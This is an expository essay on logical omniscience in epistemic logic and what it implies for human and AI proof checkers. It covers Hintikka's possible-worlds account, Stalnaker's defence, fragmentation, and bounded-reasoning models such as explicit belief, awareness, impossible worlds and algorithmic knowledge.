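# Logical omniscience and bounded reasoning in AI systems that check proofs and arguments

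## Proofs, checkers and the problem of logical omniscience

Logical omniscience means knowing every logical truth and everything that follows from what one knows. Neither people nor computers have it, but the standard mathematical account of knowledge implies that every agent does. Logicians have worried about this since the 1960s.

The problem matters for AI because language models now write proofs and other AI systems judge them. A checker is the person, program or model that judges whether a proof or argument is correct (many papers write "verifier" or "grader"). Anyone who reasons about an AI checker has to assume something about which steps it can recognise as valid. An omniscient checker is an idealisation that accepts a step exactly when the earlier lines entail it. A bounded checker accepts only what it can establish within a fixed budget of time, memory, inference steps or tokens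 (the word fragments that language models read and write). The two can disagree about a step that an author left out as obvious or one that nobody has verified.

### Arguments, proofs and gaps

An argument is a set of statements, the premises, that someone offers in support of another statement, the conclusion. Premises entail a statement if the statement is true in every case where all the premises are true. A single case with true premises and a false conclusion shows that the entailment fails, so checking favourable cases establishes an entailment only if the check covers every case.

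A formal proof is a finite list of lines in a fixed symbolic language. Each line either is a premise or an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few stated rules. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which derives Q from P and "if P then Q". A machine can check the proof by comparing each line with the rules. In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, the logicians Artemov and Kuznets (2014) use a more abstract definition, due to Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow, which requires only that a machine can check the proof. Under this definition, a proof is any string of symbols from which a fixed procedure can compute the statement proved, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the string's length.

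Mathematicians mostly publish informal proofs, which mix ordinary language with symbols, and they leave out what they expect the reader to supply. The gap between two lines of a proof consists of the missing lines needed to make every inference follow a stated rule. Nearly all informal proofs have gaps, which are not in themselves faults.

We can ask whether a step is true, whether the earlier lines entail it, and whether anyone has shown it. A small theorem illustrates the differences between these questions: if n is an odd whole number, then 8 divides n² − 1.

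If n is odd, then n = 2k + 1 for some integer k, so n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1). Since k and k + 1 are consecutive, one of them is even. Their product is therefore even, which makes 4k(k + 1) a multiple of 8. Three variants follow.

- Variant A omits the remark that k(k + 1) is even and goes straight from n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) to the conclusion.
- Variant B is a "proof" of a different theorem, and it has one line: "axioms of set theory, hence Fermat's Last Theorem". (The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aᵐ + bᵐ = cᵐ when m is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and it ran to more than a hundred pages.)
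- Variant C follows the original proof but concludes that 16 divides n² − 1. The case n = 3 refutes it, since 3² − 1 = 8.

| Variant | Is the conclusion true? | Do the earlier lines entail it? | Has anyone shown it in these lines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes, given basic arithmetic | Yes, for a reader who can supply the missing remark |
| B | Yes | Yes, as mathematicians generally accept | No |
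| C | No | No | No |

Variant C shows that a step can be true without being entailed by the earlier lines. When n = 7, n² − 1 is 48, which 16 divides, so the conclusion is true even though "n is odd" does not entail it. The conclusion also holds for n = 9, so a checker that tried only 7 and 9 would not find the error. Conversely, someone who had accepted variant C could validly infer that 16 divides 8, which is false even though the earlier lines entail it.

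A checker can err by passing an incorrect proof (false acceptance) or by failing a correct one (false rejection). Passing variant C is a false acceptance by any standard. Most mathematical readers would call failing variant A a false rejection, though a teacher who set the exercise to test the remark about k(k + 1) might well take marks off. The right verdict on variant B depends on what "correct" means. Failing B is a mistake if a proof is correct when each step follows from the earlier lines, but passing it is a mistake if a correct proof is one that establishes its conclusion for the reader.

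Most people would want a checker to pass A and fail B. Entailment cannot distinguish them, since A and B have the same answers to the first two questions. An omniscient checker passes both, and a checker that requires every gap to be filled in line by line fails both.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

The modern formal study of knowledge grew out of work by G. H. von Wright in 1951 and, above all, Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. Hintikka started from ignorance. Someone who does not know whether it is raining must allow for two situations, one with rain and one without. Looking out of the window rules out one of them. On this account, knowing something means that it is true in every situation one's information has not ruled out. Logicians usually call these situations possible worlds.

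The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of a woman named Zoe who cannot see her yard. The yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four possible worlds. In fact it contains only a hen. The hen always clucks and the dog, if there is one, never barks, so Zoe can rule out the two worlds without a hen but cannot tell whether the hen is alone or with a dog. She knows that there is a hen because this is true in both remaining worlds, but she does not know that there is a dog, since that is true in only one of them.

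The formula Kφ stands for "the agent knows that φ". It is true in a world w if and only if φ is true in every world that the agent cannot distinguish from w. Two principles follow from this definition.

Under the distribution axiom, K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ), an agent who knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ also knows ψ. The axiom is valid because if φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true in every world the agent's knowledge leaves open, so is ψ.

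The necessitation rule allows one to pass from a theorem φ to the theorem Kφ. If φ is provable in the logic, it is true in all worlds, and so in all the worlds left open to the agent. (The rule applies only to theorems. It does not license the absurd inference from "there is a dog" to "Zoe knows that there is a dog".)

Omniscience follows in a few lines. Suppose that P and Q together entail R.

1. Then P → (Q → R) is a logical truth, and hence a theorem.
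2. By necessitation, K(P → (Q → R)) is a theorem.
3. By distribution, KP → K(Q → R).
4. By distribution again, K(Q → R) → (KQ → KR).
5. Putting lines 3 and 4 together, KP → (KQ → KR).

So an agent who knows P and knows Q knows R. More premises require more applications of distribution. Let P be the facts of arithmetic used in the proof about odd numbers, let Q be "n is odd", and let R be "8 divides n² − 1". The derivation shows that the agent knows R without requiring anyone to think of writing n as 2k + 1. Now let P and Q be the set-theoretic axioms behind Fermat's Last Theorem and let R be the theorem. The same five-line derivation shows that the agent knows the theorem. The length of the proof from the premises to R plays no part in the derivation, so the theory cannot distinguish variant A from variant B.

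Both principles are hard to give up, though dropping one looks like the obvious remedy. Artemov and Kuznets point out that distribution amounts to the ability to perform modus ponens, and necessitation to the ability to recognise the valid facts of one's own theory. A rational agent should be able to do both. But even very long inferences consist of short ones, so in this logic an agent who can always take one more step already knows everything those steps lead to. They conclude that no yes-or-no restriction on knowledge will remove omniscience and leave the agent rational, and that one has to measure how much effort the reasoning takes.

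Changing which worlds the agent can tell apart does not avoid omniscience either. Many other principles in epistemic logic are disputed, such as whether someone who knows a thing also knows that they know it. Each of these corresponds to a condition on which worlds the agent can tell apart, so a logician who dislikes the principle can drop the condition. Distribution has no corresponding condition to drop, because it is valid in every model of this type, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Logics that avoid omniscience have to change the definition of knowledge or the worlds themselves.

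### Forms of omniscience

"Logical omniscience" covers several requirements, some far more demanding than others. Artemov and Kuznets list six from the textbook *Reasoning About Knowledge*, and Jago (2006) lists seven in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*.

| Form | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of valid statements | The agent knows every logical truth, however long |
| Closure under entailment | If P entails Q, an agent who knows P knows Q |
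| Closure under equivalence | If P and Q are logically equivalent, an agent who knows P knows Q |
| Closure under valid implication | If "P implies Q" is a logical truth, an agent who knows P knows Q |
| Closure under known implication | An agent who knows P, and knows that P implies Q, knows Q |
| Closure under conjunction | An agent who knows P and knows Q knows "P and Q" |
| Closure under disjunction | An agent who knows P knows "P or Q", for any Q whatever |

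Jago uses "closure under conjunction" for the reverse direction, from knowing "P and Q" to knowing each part. Closure under entailment is the strongest of these forms, and it yields all the others if it can cover several premises at once. Closure under known implication is the distribution axiom. Like closure under conjunction, it requires only a single step of reasoning, and it would be odd to call someone rational who could not take that step. The first four forms can require any number of steps.

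A person can know one statement without knowing an equivalent one, even though the two are true in exactly the same worlds. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) repeats an example of Robert Stalnaker's that uses this point against closure under equivalence. Many people can say at once whether 43 × 37 is 1591, for instance by working out 40² − 3², but most of them cannot say at once what the prime factors of 1591 are, although the answer carries the same information. A checker constantly faces the same asymmetry, since confirming a line that the author has written down is like checking the product, while finding a missing line is like finding the factors.

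Some failures of this closure have nothing to do with arithmetic or effort. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) adapt another of Stalnaker's cases. William III of England, in the seventeenth century, was not ignorant of whether England could avoid a war with France. The proposition that England could avoid such a war is logically equivalent to the same proposition with "and England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war with France" added. But William had no concept of nuclear war, so it would be strange to credit him with knowledge about it, and more time to think would not have helped him. A budget therefore captures only part of the difference between real and omniscient reasoners, though probably the larger part for a checker that understands the terms of the proof it is checking.

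### Chess and tic-tac-toe

The rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, and the rules of tic-tac-toe determine whether the first player can. A logically omniscient agent who knew the rules of both games would know both answers and how to avoid every avoidable loss. Nobody knows this much about chess, and although many people do about tic-tac-toe, others who know the rules still lose.

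Artemov and Kuznets use tic-tac-toe and chess to show what Hintikka's framework lacks. When a child loses at tic-tac-toe, the loss can be explained by immature reasoning. When an adult who knows the rules loses, the only explanation left is that the adult is not logically omniscient, which the framework rules out. The framework also can't account for the most obvious difference between the games, their size, because both are finite and logically alike. Two players can fill the nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board in at most 362,880 orders, and symmetry removes most of them. Aaronson uses a rough figure of 10⁶⁰ computational steps for perfect play on an ordinary chessboard.

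Assuming an idealised reasoner is sometimes harmless, but Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, name areas where it causes problems, including security. Much of cryptography relies on attackers being unable to factor a large number into its primes. The number determines its factors, so a logically omniscient attacker would already know them. An analyst who modelled attackers this way would have to conclude that these ciphers are broken, even if no one had attacked them.

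### Hintikka's replies

Hintikka saw the difficulty in 1962 and at first defended his rules. He suggested that his logic describes which positions a person can defend. If someone says they know certain things, and we could show them by an argument they would accept that q follows, then they cannot reasonably keep saying that they do not know whether q is true.

Jago finds that this does not match the logic. Some sentences are too long for any physical being to read, and some people reject some of the logic's rules of inference, so no argument would bring them to accept certain consequences. Replacing "an argument they would accept" with "a proof" makes the account accurate, but it no longer explains anything, because it amounts to the claim that the logic proves what it proves. The replacement also moves the account from the third question about a step to the second. With this change, a mathematician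 in 1950 who knew the axioms of set theory and professed not to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true would have counted as holding an indefensible position, though nobody yet had a proof.

By 1975 Hintikka had changed his mind. He set out four claims that cannot all be true:

1. An agent knows a statement if and only if it is true in every world that is possible for all the agent knows.
2. Some agents know one statement and fail to know another that it implies.
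3. A statement is logically true if and only if it is true in every possible world.
4. Every world that is possible for all an agent knows is logically possible.

He gave up the fourth and allowed that people may have to take into account situations that contain a contradiction too well hidden for them to find.

A defender of omniscience could instead deny the second claim, arguing that a valid conclusion is already contained in its premises and so cannot be new information. Jago replies that mathematicians plainly learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Alan Turing had made a similar point about machines, in a remark that Aaronson uses as the epigraph to his essay. Turing said that it is often useful to assume that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with the fact, but easy to forget that the assumption is false.

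Artemov and Kuznets compare Fermat's Last Theorem with the Four Colour Theorem to explain what the mathematicians got from the proof that they could not get from the statement. Stating Fermat's theorem, as variant B does, never helped anyone know that it was true. The Four Colour Theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, has a formal proof in Coq, a program for writing and checking such proofs. The proof is one very long symbolic expression. A computer that can process the expression should be able to recover the proof and verify it. Artemov and Kuznets add that a human reader most probably can do neither, so whether the expression shows that the theorem is true depends on who is checking it.

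## A checker that sees every consequence

Let Γ be the premises that an author may assume, such as the axioms of arithmetic, and let L₁, …, Lₘ be the lines of the proof. An omniscient checker accepts a line Lᵢ if and only if Γ and the earlier lines L₁, …, Lᵢ₋₁ together entail Lᵢ. It accepts the whole proof if and only if it accepts every line and the last line states the theorem. Its verdicts therefore do not depend on how long the proof is or on what any reader can follow. No machine can give these verdicts for all proofs, because no mechanical procedure can settle every question of entailment, but we can work out the checker's verdict in many particular cases.

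### Verdicts on the three variants

Let Γ contain the axioms of arithmetic, the assumption that n is an odd whole number, and the definition of k as (n − 1)/2. The proof that 8 divides n² − 1 then has four lines:

1. k is a whole number and n = 2k + 1.
2. n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1).
3. k(k + 1) is even.
4. 8 divides n² − 1.

The checker accepts all four. Variant A leaves out line 3, but k(k + 1) is even in every case where the premises are true, so lines 1 and 2 still entail line 4 given Γ.

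The checker rejects variant C because of the counterexample n = 3.

In variant B, Γ consists of the axioms of set theory and the only line is Fermat's Last Theorem. If the axioms entail the theorem, as mathematicians generally accept, the checker accepts variant B. It would have done so even before Wiles proved the theorem, because by definition its verdict depends only on the premises and the lines on the page.

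The checker also finds the exact line at which a proof first goes wrong, but it must exclude that line from the premises before checking the rest. The claim that 16 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, for example, contradicts arithmetic, and contradictory statements entail everything because they cannot all be true. A checker that kept the claim as a premise would accept whatever the author wrote next, including 0 = 1.

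### Why every gap has width zero

Suppose the checker accepts every line of a proof. Then Γ entails L₁, and Γ together with L₁ entails L₂. Since L₁ is true in every case where Γ is, Γ alone entails L₂. By the same reasoning, Γ alone entails every later line. Conversely, if Γ entails every line, the checker accepts each one, because adding the earlier lines as premises never destroys an entailment. So the checker accepts a proof exactly when Γ entails each of its lines and the last line is the theorem.

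This condition doesn't restrict the order of the lines or how they bear on one another, so an omniscient checker cannot tell a proof from a list of theorems. An author could delete every line but the last, alphabetize the others, or add theorems from an unrelated branch of mathematics, and the checker would still accept the result. It would also accept a circular proof that opened by asserting the theorem.

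The checker misses some fallacies for the same reason. Suppose a student correctly shows that 4 divides n² − 1 and continues "therefore 8 divides n² − 1". This is bad reasoning, since 4 divides 12 and 8 does not. But the premises entail that 8 divides n² − 1, so the checker accepts a line that most teachers would mark wrong.

We can define the width of a gap, for a given checker, as the number of lines an author would have to add before the checker accepted the step. For a checker that requires every inference to follow a stated rule, the gap is narrow in variant A and very wide in variant B. For an omniscient checker, both gaps have width zero, as does every other gap between premises and a conclusion they entail.

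Mathematicians usually formalise set theory in first-order logic. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930 guarantees that whenever premises in this logic entail a statement, some finite formal proof leads from them to it. An omniscient checker therefore accepts a step exactly when someone could in principle write the missing lines, even if the author hasn't written them and doesn't know how to.

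### One proposition for all of mathematics

Hintikka's account of knowledge gives a more extreme version of this checker if we add the common view that a proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. The philosopher Soysal explains why in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*. Let I be the set of worlds that an agent's information leaves open, so that the agent knows a proposition P if and only if I ⊆ P (every world in I is also in P). If mathematical truths are necessary, they hold in every world, so they are all the same proposition W, the set of all worlds. Since I ⊆ W for any agent, every agent knows W, the only true mathematical proposition.

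On this account, "8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n" and Fermat's Last Theorem are the same proposition, and a correct proof in pure mathematics repeats that proposition line after line. The formal checker ignores the gaps between lines but still treats the lines as different statements.

The account also fails for mathematical mistakes, because it identifies every mathematical falsehood, including variant C, with the empty set of worlds. The empty set entails every proposition, so anyone who believed a mathematical falsehood would believe everything. Nobody does, so the account implies that no one has ever held a false mathematical belief, as Speaks (2007) points out in *Stalnaker's theory of belief ascriptions*.

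The formal checker and the possible-worlds checker can also give different results. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, entail neither the hypothesis nor its negation. A formal checker working from those axioms rejects a one-line proof of either. But if the hypothesis is true or false at all, then either it or its negation is W, and the possible-worlds checker accepts that one without any premises. The formal definition is the better model of proof checking, because under it the result still depends on which premises an author has used.

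### Stalnaker's defence

Robert Stalnaker has defended the possible-worlds account since the 1970s, although his own examples pose problems for it. He starts with the function of beliefs. As Soysal explains his view, a person believes P if they meet two conditions. First, they are in a state that, under normal conditions, they would be in only if P were true. Second, they are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires in a world where P and their other beliefs were true.

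Closure under entailment follows naturally from the part about information. If a smoke alarm sounds only when there is smoke in the kitchen, it sounds only when there is smoke in the house, and the alarm doesn't need to reason for this to be true. On this view, omniscience is a fact about the information a state carries, and someone can carry information without being able to use it.

Stalnaker illustrates this with a machine that receives two whole numbers, an example that *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* discusses at length. One component registers whether the first is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together their states determine whether the sum is odd or even, but nothing the machine does depends on the sum until someone connects the two components to a third that compares them. Before that, Stalnaker says, the machine has the information only implicitly.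 The premises of a proof contain its conclusion in much the same way, and readers differ in whether they can derive it.

On his account, people who do not know a theorem already know the only true mathematical proposition, so he still has to explain what they are ignorant of. He answers that they are ignorant about sentences. In Soysal's example, a woman named Ola does not know that 5,801 is prime. She lacks the information that the sentence "5,801 is prime" expresses the necessary truth. That fact is contingent, because the words could have meant something else, so what she knows can leave it open.

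Some cases fit this proposal well. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz imagines walking around in a T-shirt, sure that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, and saying "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". The two temperatures are the same, so the missing information is about the Fahrenheit scale. If all mathematical ignorance were like this, the lines of a proof would have different contents again, because each would give the reader information about a different sentence.

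### Objections to the sentence view

Stalnaker himself raised the most damaging objection, and he credited other philosophers, including Saul Kripke and Hartry Field, with versions of it. In Soysal's presentation it runs roughly as follows:

1. Ola knows that each axiom of some system expresses the necessary truth.
2. She knows that anything derivable from sentences of this kind by the system's rules expresses it too.
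3. A certain sentence S is derivable from the axioms. This is itself a mathematical truth, so it holds in every world and she knows it.
4. These facts entail that S expresses the necessary truth, so she knows that as well.

S can be any theorem. If S states Fermat's Last Theorem, variant B passes again, even though we have reinterpreted its one line as a claim about a sentence. The reinterpretation gives the lines separate contents, but closure under entailment still lets the checker infer one from another.

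Speaks gives a shorter argument. Many people who have no idea whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true know what the sentence that states it means. Since the theorem is necessarily true, the proposition that the sentence means what it does entails that the sentence is true. By closure, anyone who knows what the sentence means believes that it is true. Soysal notes that Stalnaker and Jason Stanley have replied to this argument. They say that such a speaker does not really believe the proposition about meaning, and at best believes that a sentence expressing that proposition is true. Their reply blocks Speaks's argument, though it departs somewhat from the ordinary idea of knowing what a sentence means. It does not affect the argument from axioms and rules.

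Nuffer (2009), in *Stalnaker on Mathematical Information*, objects on different grounds, adapting Alonzo Church's argument about translation. If mathematical information is about sentences, an English proof and its French translation seem to inform their readers about different things, although we would normally say that both readers learned the same theorem. Nuffer argues that Stalnaker's attempt to avoid this problem fails.

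Bjerring and Tang also report an example from Field. One person believes that a 60-degree angle can be trisected with ruler and compass, and another believes that a particular map needs more than four colours. Neither belief can be true, but the first person will take out a compass and the second will take out coloured pencils. Field doubts that attitudes to sentences can explain why they act differently.

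Schwarz has his own objection, which comes from teaching his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. He started with a two-digit number with digits a and b, which equals 10a + b, or 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. He reports that she already knew everything he told her, even if we take each remark as information about words, and that the explanation only made this knowledge explicit. He concludes that hard cases like this are failures of access, where someone has the information but cannot put it into a form they can use.

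### Dividing the mind

Stalnaker responded to the argument from axioms and rules by proposing that a person can have several belief states at once, each guiding them in different situations. Each state includes every logical consequence of its own contents, but a consequence of beliefs in two different states may belong to neither. Deduction then consists in combining these states.

David Lewis wrote that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He can hardly have had all three beliefs in mind at once.

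*In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, defends this account of deduction together with the sentence view. But the account is least helpful for proofs. Soysal points out that Ola can write down all the axioms and rules before she looks for a derivation. Nothing suggests that she keeps them in separate compartments, yet she still does not know every theorem. A checker is in the same position, because the lines of the proof are already together on the page.

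Bjerring and Tang (2023) generalize this in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*. Suppose a person knows, within a single belief state, that certain premise sentences are true and that certain inference rules preserve truth. Any sentence that follows from the premises by one of these rules is then true in every world the state leaves open, so the person knows it. The same reasoning applies to every later sentence in the derivation. Two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to produce conclusions far beyond what any ordinary reasoner could work out.

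A defender could say that people never hold even two premises and a rule in one belief state. Bjerring and Tang reply that we could then no longer count on anyone to draw the easiest conclusions. Someone who knew that Rome was hot, and that if Rome was hot it had many fountains, might not conclude that it had many fountains. A defender could also say that people know a rule in general but fail to recognise an instance of it. This does happen with long formulas, but Bjerring and Tang are considering someone who understands both "S" and "if S, then T", and they cannot see what would stop that person from recognising modus ponens.

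Schwarz adds that people can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. No division of beliefs into fixed compartments explains this. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* instead attributes the limit to how a system processes the information it has. A system might detect that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third, without detecting that the first entails the third. This can happen even if the belief states aren't separate, because the failure is due to the amount of processing.

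Soysal's solution keeps the sentence view and adds that knowledge requires ability. To know a mathematical truth, Ola must have the information and a procedure that reliably gives the right answer within limited resources. The omniscient model is still correct about the information she has, but it is no longer a theory of everything she knows.

### Standard, description and design target

Soysal's division suggests that the omniscient checker has more than one use. It can be a standard of correctness, which defines the right verdict on whether a step is valid without implying that anyone reaches it. It can be a description, which predicts an actual judge's verdicts. Or it can be a design target, where a builder tries to make a checker whose verdicts are as close as possible to the omniscient ones. An argument against one of these uses may not apply to the others.

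Ola is a counterexample to the description because she accepts the axioms and the rules but not S, which follows from them. If S did not follow, she would have missed nothing and would not be a counterexample. Similarly, Schwarz mentions complaining to a cashier about the wrong change after miscounting it. This is a miscount only because the total differs from the correct one, and arithmetic remains the standard for sums however often people miscount. So the fact that people and machines miss consequences cannot show that entailment is the wrong standard of validity.

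This standard is useful even though nobody can apply it in full, because we can apply it in many cases without being omniscient. A counterexample shows that a step is invalid, and a formal proof shows that it is valid. When we have neither, the step is unverified, but it is still either valid or invalid by the standard, and later work may show which.

The standard depends on the choice of logic and premises. Some mathematicians accept that a number exists only if one can construct it, and they reject inferences that others allow. An author may assume more premises in one setting than in another. Two people who choose different logics or premises can disagree about a step without either making a mistake, so they need to state both choices when they dispute its validity.

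Thomason's *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2016) draws a related distinction in psychology. Logic specifies the problem a mind is solving, at what the computer scientist Allen Newell called the knowledge level, and other theories explain how the mind solves it. Thomason thinks mathematical examples rule out any solution to the omniscience problem within possible-worlds theory. He still keeps the theory for lack of a better one, as scientists do with other theories whose limits they know.

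He also explains why the omniscient model sometimes describes people tolerably well. Psychologists can often make good progress by assuming that people reason optimally or nearly so, but the assumption fails when the reasoning problem becomes intractable. The model correctly predicts that almost any mathematician would pass variant A, but it also predicts that they would pass variant B as a proof, which none would. So it can stand in for a competent human judge when all the gaps are narrow, but its predictions get worse as the gaps widen.

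Whether the omniscient checker is a good design target depends on what the builder wants to know. It would be nearly ideal for finding out which statements are theorems, and nobody would need to submit a proof. But examiners and journal editors usually want to know whether the author has proved the result. An examiner can see at once that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, but would still give no marks to a student who wrote only that.

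A stronger checker can be worse at judging whether authors have proved their theorems. Suppose a builder makes a checker that passes any step it can fill in for itself, and keeps improving its mathematics. The first improvements let it pass variant A, which it had wrongly rejected. If it eventually became able to reconstruct Wiles's proof unaided, it would pass variant B too. It would then be wrong about whether variant B's author had proved the theorem, even though its judgements of validity had improved all along.

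### Valid arguments and acceptable proofs

An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, whatever the steps in between. But whether a proof is acceptable depends on those steps, because they are how a reader comes to know that the conclusion is true.

Logicians have made a similar distinction in studying proofs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof-Theoretic Semantics*, Georg Kreisel separated a theory of proofs from a theory of provability. He wanted to study proofs for their own sake, while others had used them as tools for finding out what follows from what. The omniscient checker fits the theory of provability, since it accepts a line exactly when some proof of it exists. Kreisel and Dag Prawitz both treated proofs as the means by which people acquire mathematical knowledge. Prawitz has also argued that even the validity of an inference should be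 connected in some way to the activity of making inferences. If he is right, entailment is also an inadequate account of valid inference, though it remains the usual account of valid argument.

The omniscient checker is defined by two requirements, soundness and completeness, but acceptable proofs need only soundness. A sound checker accepts a step only if the earlier lines entail it, and a complete checker accepts every step they entail. Soundness rules out variant C, and it is hard to think of a setting where a proof checker should lack it. Completeness forces the checker to accept variant B. A checker that only has to be sound can reject variant B without making a mistake about validity, as long as rejection means "not shown" rather than "does not follow".

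A proof can also be acceptable without being valid. If we remove the axioms of arithmetic from Γ, the algebra in the four-line proof about odd numbers no longer follows from Γ, and the formal checker rejects the proof. A teacher would still accept it, because everyone in the classroom takes the arithmetic for granted. The axioms are easy to restore, and the argument is then valid for every audience. Its acceptability still depends on the audience, since a class that has just learned about odd and even numbers may need line 3 and a number theorist will not.

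## Logics for reasoners with limited resources

Since the 1970s, logicians have looked for models of reasoners who see some consequences of what they know and miss others. Such reasoners fall between an omniscient checker and one that requires every step to be written out.

Many of these models use propositional logic, which treats whole statements as units and combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Variant A fits into it with a little preparation. Let E be "k is even", let F be "k(k + 1) is even", and let D be "8 divides n² − 1". The earlier lines and basic arithmetic supply three premises:

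1. E → F.
2. ¬E → F (if k is odd, then k + 1 is even).
3. F → D.

Together they entail D, which a reader can check by considering even k and odd k separately. Variant A includes D and omits F. Fermat's Last Theorem needs a richer language than propositional logic, but a propositional entailment with a very long derivation raises the same problem.

### Implicit and explicit belief

In 1962 Hintikka mentioned that his formula Kφ could also mean that φ follows from what the agent knows. He did not favour this reading, but Hector Levesque took it up in 1984. Levesque called whatever follows from an agent's beliefs its implicit beliefs. This definition makes every agent logically omniscient in its implicit beliefs, so he gave a separate logic for explicit beliefs, the ones the agent actually holds.

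In that logic, an agent explicitly believes φ if and only if φ is true in every situation its beliefs leave open. A situation is like a possible world, except that it can make a statement neither true nor false, or both. "If P then Q" counts as true when P is false or Q is true. In a situation where E is both true and false, while F and D are simply false, all three premises of variant A are true but its conclusion, D, is not. An agent can therefore explicitly believe the premises without explicitly believing the conclusion. Modus ponens fails for the same reason. But the agent's powers are still unlimited in one respect, as Duc points out in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, because it knows every theorem of a relevance logic, which is weaker than classical logic but still has theorems that are hard to prove.

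Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015), in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents*, replace the single kind of explicit belief with an infinite series of levels. A statement is in level 0 if the agent can get it from its stored information by very simple steps, such as joining two beliefs with "and" or striking out an alternative that contradicts a known fact. A statement is also in level k if, for some basic statement p, it is in level k − 1 both when the agent assumes p and when it assumes ¬p. So k limits how deeply the agent may nest one case split inside another.

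D is not in level 0, because no premise settles whether k is even. If the agent assumes E, it gets F from premise 1. If it assumes ¬E, it gets F from premise 2. In both cases it then gets D from premise 3. D is therefore in level 1, and deriving the remark that variant A omits takes one case split.

Everything in a level follows from the agent's information, and if that information is finite, every propositional consequence is in some level. For a fixed k, a computer can test in polynomial time whether a statement is in level k, provided that each stored fact is a list of alternative cases. If the statement is not in level k, the step remains unverified, because the statement may be in a higher level or may not follow at all. The levels also depend on wording, so a level can contain "(P or not Q) and Q" but not the equivalent "P and Q".

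### Awareness, impossible worlds and algorithms

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in 1988 that an agent must be aware of a statement to know it. Their model gives the agent a list of statements, and the agent knows φ if and only if φ is true in every world its information leaves open and φ is on the list. The model fits the case of William III, who had no concept of nuclear war. It fits proofs less well, because anyone who has read variant B is aware of Fermat's Last Theorem in the ordinary sense. If the axioms entail the theorem, the model implies that a reader who knows the axioms also knows the theorem. We can avoid this by reserving the list for statements that the agent has worked out, but then the list alone determines which consequences of the axioms the agent knows, and the model doesn't make D any more likely to be on it than Fermat's theorem.

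Another approach builds on Hintikka's 1975 idea of worlds with hidden contradictions, for which Veikko Rantala gave a formal semantics in 1982. An agent knows φ if and only if φ is true in every world it considers possible, but some of these worlds can be logically impossible. The modeller simply stipulates which statements are true in an impossible world. Such worlds naturally represent a proof step that a checker has not verified. If the checker cannot tell whether the axioms of set theory entail Fermat's Last Theorem, then one of the worlds it considers possible is a world where the axioms are true and the theorem is not.

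What the model implies about variant A depends on which impossible worlds we admit. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, discuss two policies, which philosophers call the American and Australasian stances. The American stance lets any set of statements describe a world, so an agent can know all three premises without knowing D, and can even know "P and Q" without knowing P. The Australasian stance requires impossible worlds to obey some weaker logic, so the agent is omniscient about that logic instead. Bjerring and Skipper object that many limited reasoners don't use a weaker logic. A program that generates proofs in classical logic reasons classically until it runs out of time or memory.

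In algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced in 1994, the agent computes what it knows with an algorithm that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a statement φ. The agent knows φ if and only if the answer is "Yes". The algorithm is sound if it answers "Yes" only when φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, and "No" only when φ is false in at least one of them. A sound algorithm may answer "?" in any case.

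This model fits proof checking closely. If the worlds left open are the cases in which the earlier lines are true, a sound "Yes" means that these lines entail the next one, and a sound "No" means that there is a counterexample. A good algorithm would answer "Yes" to the omitted step in variant A, "?" to variant B and "No" to variant C. Models with only two outcomes, knowing and not knowing, give variants B and C the same one. But an algorithm can be sound by answering "?" to everything, so the three-answer model does not explain why a checker should pass variant A.

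### Choosing between these models

Halpern and Pucella describe a theorem that, for any finite list of statements, each of these approaches has a model in which the agent knows exactly the statements on the list. So does the syntactic approach, which represents knowledge as just a list. An impossible-worlds model needs only one accessible world, an impossible one where just those statements are true. An awareness model can have no accessible worlds. Every statement is then trivially true in all accessible worlds, so the agent knows exactly the statements on its awareness list. The list could contain all three premises of variant A but not D, or Fermat's theorem but no axioms. These approaches therefore don't guarantee any general principle about knowledge, not even that an agent who knows "P and Q" knows P.

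The approaches differ if the agent must consider at least one genuinely possible world. In an awareness model, everything the agent knows must then be true in that world, so the agent cannot know two contradictory statements. Algorithmic knowledge has no such restriction unless we require soundness, so without that requirement it can describe a checker that has accepted contradictory lines without detecting the contradiction. Halpern and Pucella add that these differences matter particularly when the model includes probabilities.

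They argue that the choice should depend on the application. In distributed computing, where several machines work together, acting optimally can require knowledge that no known method computes in polynomial time. In game theory, one may want to know what players will do if an equilibrium is hard to compute. Computation limits the agent in both cases, so algorithmic knowledge is the natural choice. Awareness suits agents who lack a concept better, and impossible worlds are better for showing which possibilities an agent still takes seriously.

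### How single steps add up to omniscience

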